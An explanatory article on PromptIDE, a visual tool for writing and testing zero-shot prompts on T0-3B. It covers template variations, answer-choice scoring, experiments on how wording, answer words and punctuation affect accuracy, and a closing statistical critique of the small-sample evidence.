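# PromptIDE: Hendrik Strobelt and colleagues' visual tool for writing and testing prompts

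## What problem was PromptIDE built to solve?

PromptIDE is a visual tool for writing, comparing and testing prompts, the texts people use to give tasks to language models. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the text that may follow a given text. By 2022, researchers could get a model to sort news stories or answer exam questions just by describing the task to it. But its accuracy depended heavily on how they phrased the description, and nobody could predict which phrasing would work. PromptIDE lets users try many phrasings on real examples and keep the one that performs best.

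Hendrik Strobelt, Albert Webson, Victor Sanh, Benjamin Hoover, Johanna Beyer, Hanspeter Pfister and Alexander Rush made the tool. They posted a preprint of their paper, *Interactive and visual prompt engineering for ad-hoc task adaptation*, in August 2022 and presented it on 20 October at IEEE VIS, an academic conference on visualization. They then published it in the first 2023 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Visualization and Computer Graphics*.

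Strobelt is a visualization researcher who has worked at IBM Research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since 2017. His doctorate, according to Möbius (2026) in *Found his calling*, was on ways to display large collections of documents. Webson, Sanh and Rush had experience with prompting from their work on T0, a family of open models that Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained on a large mixture of tasks written as prompts. Sanh managed the collection of those prompts, Webson selected the datasets and led the analysis of the results, and Rush helped develop the language in which contributors wrote the prompts. PromptIDE uses the same language and runs on T0-3B, the three-billion-parameter version of T0.

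In November 2023, xAI gave the name PromptIDE to a different product, a code editor for prompting its Grok-1 model (*Announcing PromptIDE*, 2023).

### Labelled data or a description in words

The paper describes two hypothetical users, a journalist searching legal proceedings and an analyst searching company filings. Both know their documents well, but training models isn't their job. Their questions are also ad hoc. The journalist, for example, may need to find a certain kind of court document for only one story.

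The older way to automate such a search is supervised training. Someone reads and labels many documents, a specialist trains a model to reproduce the labels, and together they test it on documents that were not used in training. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that labels are expensive and often require experts, and that the cost grows with every new task. For a question that someone asks only once, labelling may take longer than reading the documents.

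In zero-shot prompting, a model does a task from a description in words, with no solved examples and no further training. Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt. Zero-shot prompting appeals to the journalist because it is fast. As Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) observed of few-shot prompting in *Calibrate Before Use*, changing the prompt produces a new model at once, and people without technical expertise can do it.

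Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, tried to measure how much labelling a prompt can save. They trained the same model in two ways on growing amounts of data, once with a generic classifying layer on top and once with a prompt that described the task. They then calculated how many extra labelled examples the classifier needed to catch up. The prompt was worth about 3,500 examples on MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, about 750 on a set of yes-or-no questions, and about 280 on a smaller inference test. On one of the eight tasks, which concerns the meanings of words in context, the prompt made results worse. These models still received training, so the figures don't predict how much labelling the journalist would save with a model that gets no further training. They do indicate that a sentence of instruction can provide information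 that would otherwise take hundreds of labels to supply.

### Templates and answer choices

To sort ten thousand articles, a user writes one prompt template, a text with slots that the program fills in from each article to make a separate prompt. The PromptIDE paper gives an example for news stories, in which the template has a slot for the article followed by the question "In which section of a newspaper would the text appear?"

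The second ingredient is the answer choices, each tied to one label of the task. Here they are World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. PromptIDE scores each choice by the probabilities the model gives its words after the filled-in template, and takes the highest-scoring choice as the prediction instead of having the model write a reply.

Poor wording can cause errors in the answer choices as well as in the question, though this is less obvious. In a test with no solved examples, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, sort encyclopedia entries into fourteen topics of equal size. It chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". They traced part of the imbalance to how common each topic's name was in ordinary text. GPT-3 predicted topics with more common names more often, with a moderate correlation of 0.67. A user who names a category with a rare word may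 therefore lose accuracy on it even if the question is clear.

### What was known about wording by 2022

Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's results change when the wording or format of a prompt changes but the task does not. Researchers had plenty of evidence of it before PromptIDE. In the starkest example from their study of few-shot prompting, Zhao and colleagues gave a smaller GPT-3 model four solved examples of film-review sentiment. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4% depending only on the order of the examples. They also found that different formats for the same task gave different average results. Perez and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that differed by a single comma performed differently.

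T0 was partly an attempt to make a model less sensitive to how a new task is phrased. Webson and colleagues reasoned that training it on many phrasings of each task should help. Thirty-six contributors wrote the prompts and were told to make each one grammatical and understandable to a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task. The approach partly worked. When the team increased the number of prompts per training dataset from one to an average of 5.7, the spread of results across test prompts narrowed on seven of eleven datasets and the median rose on eight. The team also compared T0 with GPT-3 on one inference test, using the same ten prompts. GPT-3 reached 58.8% with one prompt and stayed near chance with the other nine.

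T0 was still quite sensitive to prompt wording. The PromptIDE paper motivates the tool with a finding it takes from this work, that templates approved by human editors could still differ by more than 10 accuracy points. The T0 paper reports medians and interquartile ranges rather than that figure, but its results imply gaps at least that large. On CB, a small inference dataset, the main T0 model had a median accuracy of 78.6% across templates but a mean of only 70.1%. At least half the templates therefore scored 78.6% or more, and the rest must have averaged below 62% to pull the mean down that far. This puts the best and worst templates at least 17 points apart.

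Clearer instructions did not always help either. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when Webson and colleagues removed the instructions from their prompts, an improvement that even a careful editor would have struggled to predict.

Le Scao and Rush had seemingly found the opposite. In nearly all their experiments, the difference between sensible prompts was indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between training runs. But they were training the model on the task, which gave it a chance to adapt to a clumsy prompt. Zero-shot users don't train the model, so the wording has to be right from the start. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests why the problem was most acute for PromptIDE's intended users.

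In 2022, the usual way to find a good prompt was to write dozens of templates and test them all. This works, but it takes a lot of scripting, and the user ends up with a ranking but little idea of why one template beat another.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *CombEval* (2026), a test of counting problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lost less than one point when it had to solve both the original and a reworded version of each problem, while weaker models lost noticeably more. But in *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and changes of spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models in the study.

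### PromptSource

The approved templates came from PromptSource, an editor for prompts and a public collection of them (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, *PromptSource*, 2022). In January 2022, the collection held 2,052 English prompts for 170 datasets, from almost 50 contributors.

A contributor first browses a dataset, then writes a template in Jinja, a small language that programmers normally use to generate web pages. Each time the contributor saves the template, the editor displays it filled in with a real example. The contributor adds notes, such as which answers are valid and whether the prompt keeps to the dataset's original task, and then writes more versions. The guidelines call for five to ten deliberately varied prompts per dataset. Other contributors review each prompt before it enters the collection. They check, among other things, that the prompt is in natural language and that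 an adult with no special knowledge could understand what to do.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledged that such a review had limits. When people label data, researchers can measure how often two of them agree, but there is no comparably simple measure of a prompt's quality. In early experiments, they noticed that prompts listing the valid answers tended to do better than prompts that didn't, so they recommended listing them. Beyond that, a reviewer could judge whether a template was clear and correct, but couldn't tell from the text alone whether a model would do well with it. The editor showed the filled-in prompt but not a model's answer to it.

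Like PromptSource, PromptIDE uses Jinja for its templates. Its makers chose Jinja partly because it made the whole PromptSource collection available in the new tool, where users can look through the community's templates for a dataset and copy one as a starting point. PromptIDE adds a running model and a display of its answers.

### Four goals, and a person in charge

The team set four goals for the tool. It should handle many kinds of task, from sorting documents to answering multiple-choice questions. It should give quick feedback from real data, so that users can tell within moments of typing a prompt if the phrasing works badly. Users should choose the final prompt based on scores. The chosen prompt should also be easy to export, so that an analyst can use it outside the tool, for example to search an archive.

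The second and third goals conflict, because feedback is quick when the model has only a few examples to process, but a score means little unless it covers many. Strobelt and colleagues therefore have the user explore prompts on a small amount of data first, then move the promising ones to a larger test.

Programs that search for prompts automatically already existed. Some look for a better sequence of words, others for strings of numbers that don't correspond to words. Nayak and colleagues preferred prompts written by people because a person can read them, alter them and use them with another model. There was also some evidence that hand-written prompts worked better. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) cites a comparison in which they beat automatically searched prompts on average. But in Webson and Pavlick's own experiments,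 misleading prompts often did as well as sensible ones, so intuitions about prompts need to be tested.

The better argument for a person, to my mind the decisive one in the paper's own examples, is about what the labels mean.

One news story shown in PromptIDE reports that IBM plans to have its largest workforce since 1991. Many readers would file it under Business, but the dataset labels it Science and Technology. An automatic search for prompts would look for wording that reproduces that label. A journalist or an analyst can see that the category is doubtful, decide which distinction they need, and reword the question or the answer choices to match. PromptIDE relies on users to work out from the scores what to change, since it offers no suggestions.

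PromptIDE also assumes that its users have some labelled examples. The tool can mark a prediction as right or wrong only if someone has already supplied the right answer, both for the first twenty or so examples and for the larger test. Each prediction is zero-shot, because the model receives no further training and sees no solved examples, but users rely on labelled examples to choose the prompt.

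Perez and colleagues argued that anyone who uses extra labelled examples to pick a prompt should count them as part of the data used. In their experiments on recalling facts, prompts chosen with only five labelled examples closed just 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Much of the benefit of a good prompt therefore came from the labels people had used to find it. Webson and colleagues accepted this argument when they evaluated T0, so they refused to select prompts by their scores and reported the median score across all prompts.

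Three of T0's developers then helped build a tool for that kind of selection. The two decisions are consistent because they serve different purposes. An evaluation of T0 has to show how the model performs for someone without labels, but the journalist wants a prompt that works and can reasonably spend an afternoon labelling a hundred documents to get one.

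## How does PromptIDE work?

PromptIDE runs in a web browser as one long page with four foldable sections. The user works down the page, first browsing the data, then trying many variations of a prompt, refining one, and testing it on a larger sample. The layout imitates Jupyter notebooks, which are scrolling documents that combine code with its results. These notebooks were already popular with language researchers. Strobelt and colleagues preferred a single page to a separate screen for each step because they thought scrolling would help users remember where everything was.

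The paper's running example is the news-sorting task described above, which uses a standard dataset called AG News.

### Browsing the data

The user first chooses a dataset, either from the public collection hosted by the company Hugging Face or from their own file. PromptIDE lists the fields in each example. In the AG News dataset, for instance, each example has the story's text and a label.

The label is a number that gives the topic's position on the list, counting from zero, so the IBM story's label of 3 means the fourth topic. The user must list the answer choices in the dataset's order and add a short instruction to look up the right answer by its position. If they put Sports before World, the tool would mark correct predictions as wrong.

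The user can also learn things from reading examples that aren't clear from the field names. When Strobelt and colleagues browsed a well-known dataset for classifying sentiment, they found the fields they expected, but some of the sentences were very short and of low quality. The user can click on a typical example to keep it in view while writing prompts.

### Trying many wordings at once

In the second section, the user writes a template using ordinary text, dataset fields, and up to three template variables, named q1, q2 and q3. The user lists alternative wordings for each variable, and PromptIDE builds a template from every combination of these wordings.

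Suppose the user writes three ways to introduce the story (q1), three ways to ask for its topic (q2) and two ways to end the prompt (q3). These eight snippets combine into 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 templates. PromptIDE tries each template on up to twenty examples, which makes up to 360 prompts. With four possible topics, the model scores up to 1,440 answers.

Since every introduction appears with every question and every ending, the user can see whether a wording helps in general or only alongside certain other wordings. But the number of templates grows quickly. Five wordings for each of three variables make 125 templates and 2,500 prompts, and a fourth variable would make 625 templates and 12,500 prompts. Strobelt and colleagues describe choosing how many variables to support as part of a constant fight between flexibility and simplicity. An early version had only one variable, which could go only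 at the beginning or end of the prompt, and it tested each wording on a single example.

Each template appears as a card, with the wording of q1 in red, q2 in blue and q3 in gold. A bar on the card shows how many examples the model has got right. PromptIDE runs all the templates on one example, re-sorts the cards to put the highest scores on top, and then moves on to the next example.

The user can stop the run at any point. If every card is doing badly after six examples, there is little reason to wait for the other fourteen before trying new wordings. Picking a winner this early is riskier. After three examples, a card can only have a score of zero, one, two or three, so many of the eighteen cards must be tied and the order at the top means very little.

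PromptIDE doesn't let users stop the larger test early, because it is meant to measure how a prompt does across the whole sample. A partial run might cover an unrepresentative batch, such as a string of sports stories. The browser controls the first run, which ends if the user closes the page, but the larger test is controlled by the server and finishes anyway.

### Why templates use Jinja

The team chose Jinja partly because it gave them access to PromptSource's templates, and partly because they would have had to explain and maintain a language of their own. They also considered Python, a general programming language, but worried that attackers could exploit it once the public could send prompts to the server.

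Jinja reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. According to Jinja's documentation, even a sandbox, which restricts what a template can do, isn't perfect security on its own. A small template can still produce so much text that it uses up the server's memory or processing time.

Bach and colleagues, who built PromptSource, had also chosen Jinja, as a compromise between code and fixed rules. They first experimented with prompts written as code, but the programs were difficult to interpret and analyse. Fixed rules were too limited, since nobody could list enough of them to cover every task and data format. Jinja is technically a complete programming language, so they encouraged contributors to keep the logic in their templates simple.

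### Scoring the answer choices

To decide which answer the model prefers, PromptIDE calculates the average log-likelihood of each answer choice. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and a possible answer, it assigns a probability to each token of the answer, taking into account the prompt and any earlier tokens. PromptIDE takes the logarithms of these probabilities, adds them up and divides by the number of tokens:

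average log-likelihood = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the best answer has the average log probability closest to zero.

The division by n can change the result. In this example, the probabilities are invented:

| Answer choice | Token probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Average |
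|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.30 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Science and technology | 0.20, 0.90, 0.90 | −1.82 | −0.61 |

PromptIDE would predict "Science and technology" because it has the better average, even though "Sports" has the better sum. The probability of the whole phrase "Science and technology" is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.16, roughly half that of "Sports". *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out that sums can be converted into the model's own probabilities for the competing answers, whereas the average is a widely used heuristic that can't be interpreted this way.

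Averaging avoids the bias that sums have against long answers. Each extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, however well the answer fits. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) observed this bias in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* when they had Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, sort a Yahoo dataset by topic with no solved examples. Using the sum, the model predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

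Averaging spread the predictions more evenly across short and long labels, but it introduced a new bias toward predicting "Business & Finance". After "Business &", the next word is almost certain to be "Finance", which raises the label's average whatever the text is about. Similarly, in the invented example, "and" and "technology" have high probabilities because of the word "Science", not because of the story.

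Neither rule is clearly more accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also compared them with five solved examples in the prompt, using a score that gives every category equal weight. On AG News, Llama 3.1 scored 85.3 with the average and 83.8 with the sum. Across their eight datasets, the average scored half a point higher than the sum with Llama 3.1 and one point lower with Mistral 7B, another open model. These differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs.

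It is still unclear which rule works better with newer models. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested nine open models on five datasets and found that both rules had a mean accuracy of 72.3% when the models answered in plain text. When the models answered in JSON, a structured data format, accuracy was 68.1% for the average and 71.3% for the sum. Averaging only the tokens at which the possible answers diverge raised the average's accuracy to 71.5%. In the example above, this would leave only "Science", with a score of −1.61, and "Sports" would win.

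*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes two other corrections. One is to divide an answer's score by the answer's length in bytes, so that the score doesn't depend on how a model splits words into tokens. The other is to subtract the score the answer gets after an empty or neutral prompt, which measures how much the actual prompt raised the answer's probability. The second would help with the bias Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, which favoured topics with common names. PromptIDE makes neither correction, so its users must deal with such biases by rewording the answer choices.

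The choice of rule also affects comparisons with other work on T0. *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting* (2022) scores T0's answers with the same average as PromptIDE, but Sanh, Webson and colleagues used the sum in their original evaluation of T0, for simplicity. The two rules always give the same result when the answers have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a template's accuracy in PromptIDE can differ from its accuracy in the T0 paper, even with the same model and examples.

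### Refining one prompt

When a card looks promising, the user copies its template to the third section to edit it by hand. Because the model has only one template to run, it can process a batch of twenty examples quickly enough for the user to change a word and immediately try again. The user can also try the template on other batches, which helps them notice if an edit only worked on the first one.

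Each example appears as a small tile, green if the prediction was right and grey if it was wrong. A grey tile shows both the predicted answer and the correct one.

Above the tile, a row of bars compares the answer choices, from most to least probable, with the correct answer in green. If the first two bars are almost the same height, the prediction was close to a coin flip, and even a correct one could easily become wrong after the next edit. If the prediction was wrong but the green bar is nearly as tall as the first, a small change of wording may be enough to fix it. A tiny green bar suggests a bigger problem with the question, the answer choices or the label.

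PromptIDE scales each chart so that its tallest bar has full height. The bars therefore show only how the answers compare with each other, and a leading answer with a very low probability looks the same as one with a high probability. Users can open a panel for the example and display the probability of each choice. The panel also contains the prompt, the correct answer and the text the model generated.

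An early version of PromptIDE gave each answer choice its own colour. The language researchers on the team didn't need to follow an answer from one example to the next and found the colours distracting. The scheme also couldn't work for exam questions, because each question has its own set of answers and the tool would soon have run out of distinguishable colours. The team dropped the scheme and used green for the correct answer everywhere.

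### Testing on a larger sample

The user can then run the refined prompt on a larger sample (100 examples in the version the paper shows). The fourth section displays the results, starting with a bar split into right and wrong predictions.

The confusion matrix below it is a grid that counts how often the model predicted each answer for each true label. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. A large number anywhere else means the model often mistakes one category for another, and the user can click on that cell to read the examples it counts. In some tasks, the choices vary between examples but the correct answers still fall into groups, so the grid covers the ten most common groups. If the correct answers don't fall into groups, PromptIDE leaves the grid out.

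PromptIDE has a table of the model's most likely tokens, which helps users spot badly worded answer choices. The confusion matrix can't reveal this problem because it covers only the answers the user offered.

For each test example, the tool records the five tokens that the model ranks highest as its output, whether or not they belong to an answer choice. It then groups the examples by their true label. Within each group, it counts how often each token appeared in the top five and averages the token's rank over those appearances, where 1 is the best rank. The table lists the most frequent tokens first and marks the one with the best average rank in green.

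Suppose the journalist is sorting court documents and one category is called "Pleading". In a made-up example of ten documents with this label, "Complaint" appears in the top five eight times, with an average rank of 1.5, while "Pleading" appears three times, with an average rank of 4.3. The prompt may be fine, but the model is much more likely to predict "Complaint" for these documents. The journalist can change the answer choice to "Complaint", keep it tied to the same label, and run the test again. Strobelt and colleagues found a similar mismatch in AG News's Science and Technology category.

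The user should read the two columns together, since a token that appeared only once, in first place, has a perfect average rank. It also helps to check the other labels. If "Complaint" is just as common among the journalist's verdicts and contracts, making it an answer choice would put those documents in the wrong category. The user can find candidate words in the table, but needs another test to find out whether they improve accuracy.

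### Behaviour instead of internal workings

PromptIDE treats the model as a black box. Everything it displays comes from the model's outputs, and nothing from the calculations inside.

Strobelt had previously worked on *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), which took the opposite approach by displaying the hidden states of recurrent neural networks. These networks read a text one word at a time, and the hidden state is a long list of numbers that they update at each word. A user selected a phrase, saw which numbers stayed high throughout it, and searched for other passages with the same pattern. If all of those passages were inside brackets, for example, the user could suspect that the numbers encoded whether a word was inside brackets.

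PromptIDE serves people who only use networks, a group that LSTMVis's makers left for future work while they focused on people who design or train them. A journalist can easily reword a question, but can't do much with the knowledge that a certain number inside the model responds to brackets.

PromptIDE doesn't use the model's internals, which also makes it easier to use with other models. Strobelt and colleagues ran it on T0-3B but write that it can work with any available language model. It does need token probabilities, so it wouldn't work with a service that returns only finished text. Cook and Song classify methods that read token probabilities as white-box, while the PromptIDE team uses the term black-box.

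PromptIDE can show that one wording works better than another, but not why. The user has to guess the reason and test the guess with another prompt.

### The prompt cart and the export

Users can save promising prompts from the variation cards or the refinement section in a cart, like the one on a shopping website. If a prompt has been through the larger test, PromptIDE attaches the result, so users can compare prompts by score. They can also send a prompt back from the cart for more work. A second, read-only cart contains the PromptSource templates for the same dataset.

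After choosing a prompt, the user exports it from the cart as a JSON file. Strobelt and colleagues call the file and the original language model together an ad-hoc model. The user can give it one document at a time through a simple interface or have a script run it on a whole archive. Anyone who loads the prompt into other software should keep the same model and scoring rule, because the accuracy measured in PromptIDE applies only to that combination.

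## What did PromptIDE show about the effect of wording?

In 2022, Strobelt and colleagues tried the tool on three standard tasks: sorting news stories, answering exam questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In all three, the language model T0-3B's results depended on the prompt's wording, often on details a person would barely notice, such as the name of a category, a capital letter or a question mark.

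The three cases demonstrate the tool and are not controlled experiments. The text gives accuracy figures only for the sentence task. For the other two, it reports which wording did better but not by how much.

### News topics

For AG News, the team combined alternative wordings in two template variables, then refined one of the better templates. Some of the remaining errors were on stories whose category was debatable, like the IBM story. In the larger test, the team then found a problem with the answer choices. The word for one of the four topics was "Technology", but for stories on that topic, "Science" appeared more often in the table of the model's top-ranked tokens.

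The team changed the answer word to "Science" and ran the test again. Performance increased "substantially", but the text doesn't give the accuracy before or after, or the number of stories tested.

T0-3B probably favoured "Science" because of its training. BigScience, the open research project that produced T0, lists AG News among the model's training datasets. Sanh, Webson and colleagues used seven prompts for AG News in training. In six of them the answer for this topic was "Science and technology", and in the seventh it was "Scientist". A model trained on these prompts would be likely to start its answer with "Science".

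The journalist sorting court documents would be using categories that T0-3B hadn't been trained on, so there might be no single best word to switch to.

### Exam questions

RACE is a set of reading comprehension questions from English exams, each with four possible answers. T0-3B hadn't trained on RACE, but it had trained on other multiple-choice questions.

The team labelled the options A to D and had the model choose a letter. They varied how the prompt introduced the passage, and tried three ways to introduce the options: "Possible answers:", "Choose between A, B, C and D:", or nothing. "Choose between A, B, C and D:" did consistently worse than the other two, however the prompt introduced the passage. This is surprising, because it's the only one that specifies which answers are allowed.

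They then tried starting the prompt with an explicit instruction. Most of these instructions made no difference, and some made results worse, including "Please select the correct answer among all of the options." The text doesn't report the accuracy of any of these variations or how many questions the team used to compare them.

The team tested one refined prompt on 100 questions and noticed that the model often produced "E", although no question had a fifth option. PromptIDE compares only the listed answers, so it couldn't count "E" as the model's choice. The team also noticed that "C" was the second most frequent prediction whenever it was wrong.

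Strobelt and colleagues suggest that both patterns come from the training data, which included multiple-choice datasets with three to eight options. Every such dataset has an A, a B and a C, so these letters would be especially common answers. The researchers present this as a hint that needs more investigation, and they ran no control, such as shuffling the options to see whether the model still leaned toward C.

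The explanation accounts better for the model's preference for "E" than for its preference for "C". The paper cites COS-E, a set of common-sense questions, as the dataset with three options. But some of the T0 prompts that Sanh, Webson and colleagues list for COS-E have options lettered A to E, so the model had been trained on questions with "E" as a possible answer. "A" and "B" would have been at least as common in training as "C", so training is a weaker explanation for that preference.

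### Does one sentence follow from another?

The third dataset, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), consists of pairs of texts. The task is to decide whether the second text must be true if the first is. In the paper's example, the first text reports that Steve Jobs resigned from Apple after executives attacked him over a lack of new products, and the second states that he worked for Apple. The right answer is yes. Sanh, Webson and colleagues had kept all datasets of this kind out of T0's training, so this was the furthest of the three tasks from T0's training data.

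Strobelt and colleagues took a set of sensible instructions from earlier work and ran them on 20 pairs. Accuracy ranged from 70% (14 correct answers) for the best instruction to 50% (10 correct) for the worst, which is about what guessing would achieve.

Most of the errors were on pairs where the second text did follow from the first. The choice of answer words may partly explain them. For these pairs, "No" outranked "Yes" more often than the reverse, but "True" usually outranked "False", and lower-case "yes" usually outranked lower-case "no". The same model could therefore appear right or wrong on these pairs, depending on which answer words the user listed.

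The team writes that changing the answer words would improve performance, but reports no test of this. The text also describes these rankings only for pairs where the right answer was yes. A model that ranked "True" higher for every pair would do just as well on those pairs but get all the others wrong.

Next, the team put the answer choices into the prompt. Adding "True or false?" to the end improved every template, but putting the choices at the beginning did not help. The text gives no figures for either change.

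Finally, they tried instructions that asked for the wrong task. "Is this grammatically correct" did better than "does this imply that", although only the second asks about the relationship between the texts. When the team removed the question marks from the part of the template that all the wordings shared, the sensible instructions consistently beat the misleading and irrelevant ones. Strobelt and colleagues suspect that the model was using question marks as a shortcut. Again, the text doesn't give the size of the differences or the number of pairs they used.

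### Instructions that ask for the wrong task

The misleading instructions came from Webson and Pavlick, who had studied the same question more systematically. Albert Webson worked on both papers and the templates overlap, so PromptIDE's results don't independently confirm the earlier ones. But the earlier study has the figures the demonstration lacks, and together the two help separate the effects of the instruction, the answer words, and punctuation or position.

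Webson and Pavlick wrote over 30 templates for judging whether one text follows from another. They finished the main set before testing it, so that they couldn't adjust the wording to get a particular result. Some templates gave sensible instructions. Others asked for a related task or an unrelated one, put an irrelevant sentence between the two texts, or added nothing to them. They combined the templates with 13 sets of answer words and tested models with 235 million to 175 billion parameters. In most experiments, the models also got between 4 and 256 solved examples.

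T0-3B was one of the models they tested on RTE with no solved examples, as in PromptIDE. These are its accuracies with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, with means calculated from the scores of the individual templates:

| Type of template | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible instruction | "Does this imply that…" | 62.1% | 71.5% | 65.7% |
| Related task | "Can that be paraphrased as…" | 63.5% | 69.7% | 65.3% |
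| Unrelated task | "Is this grammatically correct?" | 56.7% | 69.7% | 64.8% |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark about zoning in American cities | 55.2% | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| No added text | The two texts alone | 60.3% | 64.3% | 62.3% |

Asking for the right task raised the model's average score by less than one percentage point compared with asking for the wrong one, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The model scored 68.6% with the question about grammar and 66.8% with "Does this imply that". With no instruction, it scored only about three points lower than with a sensible one. Irrelevant sentences led to the lowest average score, but the results varied so much that this difference wasn't significant either.

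Training on solved examples closed the remaining gap between irrelevant sentences and sensible instructions. After training on 32 examples, T0-3B had a median accuracy of 75.5% with sensible instructions and 76.0% with irrelevant sentences.

The models did not appear to ignore their instructions. Webson and Pavlick point out that a model that ignored the template would do equally well with every template, but these models showed consistent differences between types. T0++, a version of T0 with 11 billion parameters and more training datasets, did significantly better with sensible instructions than with any other type.

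But even T0++ often failed to follow the prompt's instructions. It scored 78% on RTE with a template that instructed it to say whether the text was grammatical. Every text in the dataset is grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would always answer yes and score 52.7%. T0++ was evidently still judging whether the second text followed from the first.

A low score is harder to interpret. When the template asked "Is this French?", T0++ scored 48.4%, close to the 47.3% it would get by following the instruction and answering no every time. But its accuracy also fell to 48.0% with an irrelevant sentence about boiling bonito flakes, which didn't tell it how to answer. T0++ may have scored low on the French question because the wording disrupted its answers, not because it followed the instruction.

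A newer study avoids this ambiguity by giving instructions with a clear, checkable result. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) asked Qwen3.5 models to choose an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions each model could answer correctly when asked normally. On the middle-school part of RACE, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still gave the right answer to 95.7% of these questions, compared with 80.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 4.2% for the 27-billion-parameter model.

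The problem that Webson and Pavlick described therefore persists in small models but has largely disappeared in a mid-sized one, at least in this model family and on this task. At sizes in between, wording can determine whether a model follows an instruction at all. When Farajidizaji and Raina asked the 9-billion-parameter model for the opposite of the true sentiment in financial news, it failed to comply 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings of the same request. With that much variation, one wording must have worked almost every time and another only rarely.

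### Answer words

Webson and Pavlick found that the choice of answer words mattered much more than the choice of template. They tried "yes" and "no", close equivalents such as "agree" and "disagree", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" meant that the second text followed from the first. With 32 training examples and its best sensible template, ALBERT, the smallest model, had a median accuracy 22.2 points higher with "yes" and "no" than with the same words reversed.

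The gap is encouraging evidence that the meaning of the answer words matters, since a model that had learned nothing about what "yes" and "no" mean should learn the reversed pair just as easily. But the models were much slower to learn with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", even though a person would treat the pairs as almost interchangeable. And a misleading template with "yes" and "no" often beat a sensible template with "cat" and "dog" by a wide margin.

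Webson and Pavlick also found an effect of capital letters, similar to PromptIDE's case. For the same example, GPT-3 often gave "yes" a higher probability than "no" but gave "Yes" a lower probability than "No". Since capitalization doesn't change the meaning of these words, some apparent errors of judgement must come from the form of the answer.

The mismatch in AG News is different, and I think it is weak evidence that the model misunderstands the question. Several of the T0 prompts ask for a story's topic without listing the possible answers, so "science" is a good reply for a story about science. The model can follow the question and still score poorly because the user listed a different word as the answer. PromptIDE's table of top-ranked tokens also makes this error relatively easy to fix.

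### Punctuation and position

Webson and Pavlick also tested punctuation. Their irrelevant templates put the second text in quotation marks and ended with a question mark, to match the sensible ones. When they removed these marks, ALBERT and T0-3B did substantially worse with the irrelevant templates, but not significantly worse with the sensible ones.

This fits the question-mark result in PromptIDE, although Webson and Pavlick also removed quotation marks and used models trained on solved examples. In both cases, punctuation seems to have helped the bad templates perform better. Without it, the content of the instruction mattered more.

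One possible reason is that T0 had trained on tasks that involve comparing two texts, such as deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Two texts and a question mark may have been enough to make the model compare them, regardless of the question's wording. Neither study tested this, and punctuation can't fully explain the effect. For T5, the model that T0 was built on, removing the marks did not significantly change performance with the irrelevant templates and sometimes improved it with the sensible ones.

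In PromptIDE, "True or false?" helped T0-3B only at the end of a prompt. The phrase gives a reader the same information at the beginning, so its effect is also hard to attribute to meaning. Perhaps "true" and "false" became more likely as answers because they came just before the model's response.

Hints of this kind don't reliably help, either. When Webson and Pavlick appended them, performance often fell. Someone who found in PromptIDE that the phrase helped on one task would have to test it again on the next.

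## How far can the evidence be trusted?

PromptIDE's only accuracy figures for the effect of wording come from 20 text pairs in the entailment task. T0-3B classified 14 of them correctly with the best instruction and 10 with the worst.

### Twenty examples

A gap of four answers could easily be luck. If the two instructions were equally good and the model had seen a separate set of 20 pairs with each, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large (about 1.3 standard errors) roughly one time in five. Researchers usually look for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in twenty.

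PromptIDE runs every template on the same examples, so a paired test fits better. This test counts only the disagreements, meaning the examples on which one instruction succeeded and the other failed. With scores of 14 against 10, the evidence is strongest if there were exactly four disagreements and the higher-scoring instruction succeeded on all of them. If the instructions were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and the probability of four tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Any other set of disagreements that produces 14 against 10 is weaker evidence. If the higher-scoring instruction succeeded on six and failed on two, for instance, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 0.29.

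The same percentages on 100 independent examples per instruction would give a z of about 2.9, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries. The instructions may well differ, but 20 examples are too few to establish it. Webson and Pavlick's results for the same model and task suggest a smaller difference, since their sensible instructions were only about nine points apart.

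Strobelt and colleagues were also comparing the best and worst templates in a set. Even if five templates were each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, the best and worst would differ by about five answers on average over 20 examples. Real templates tend to fail on the same examples, which shrinks the gap, but a gap of four between the best and worst is still unremarkable.

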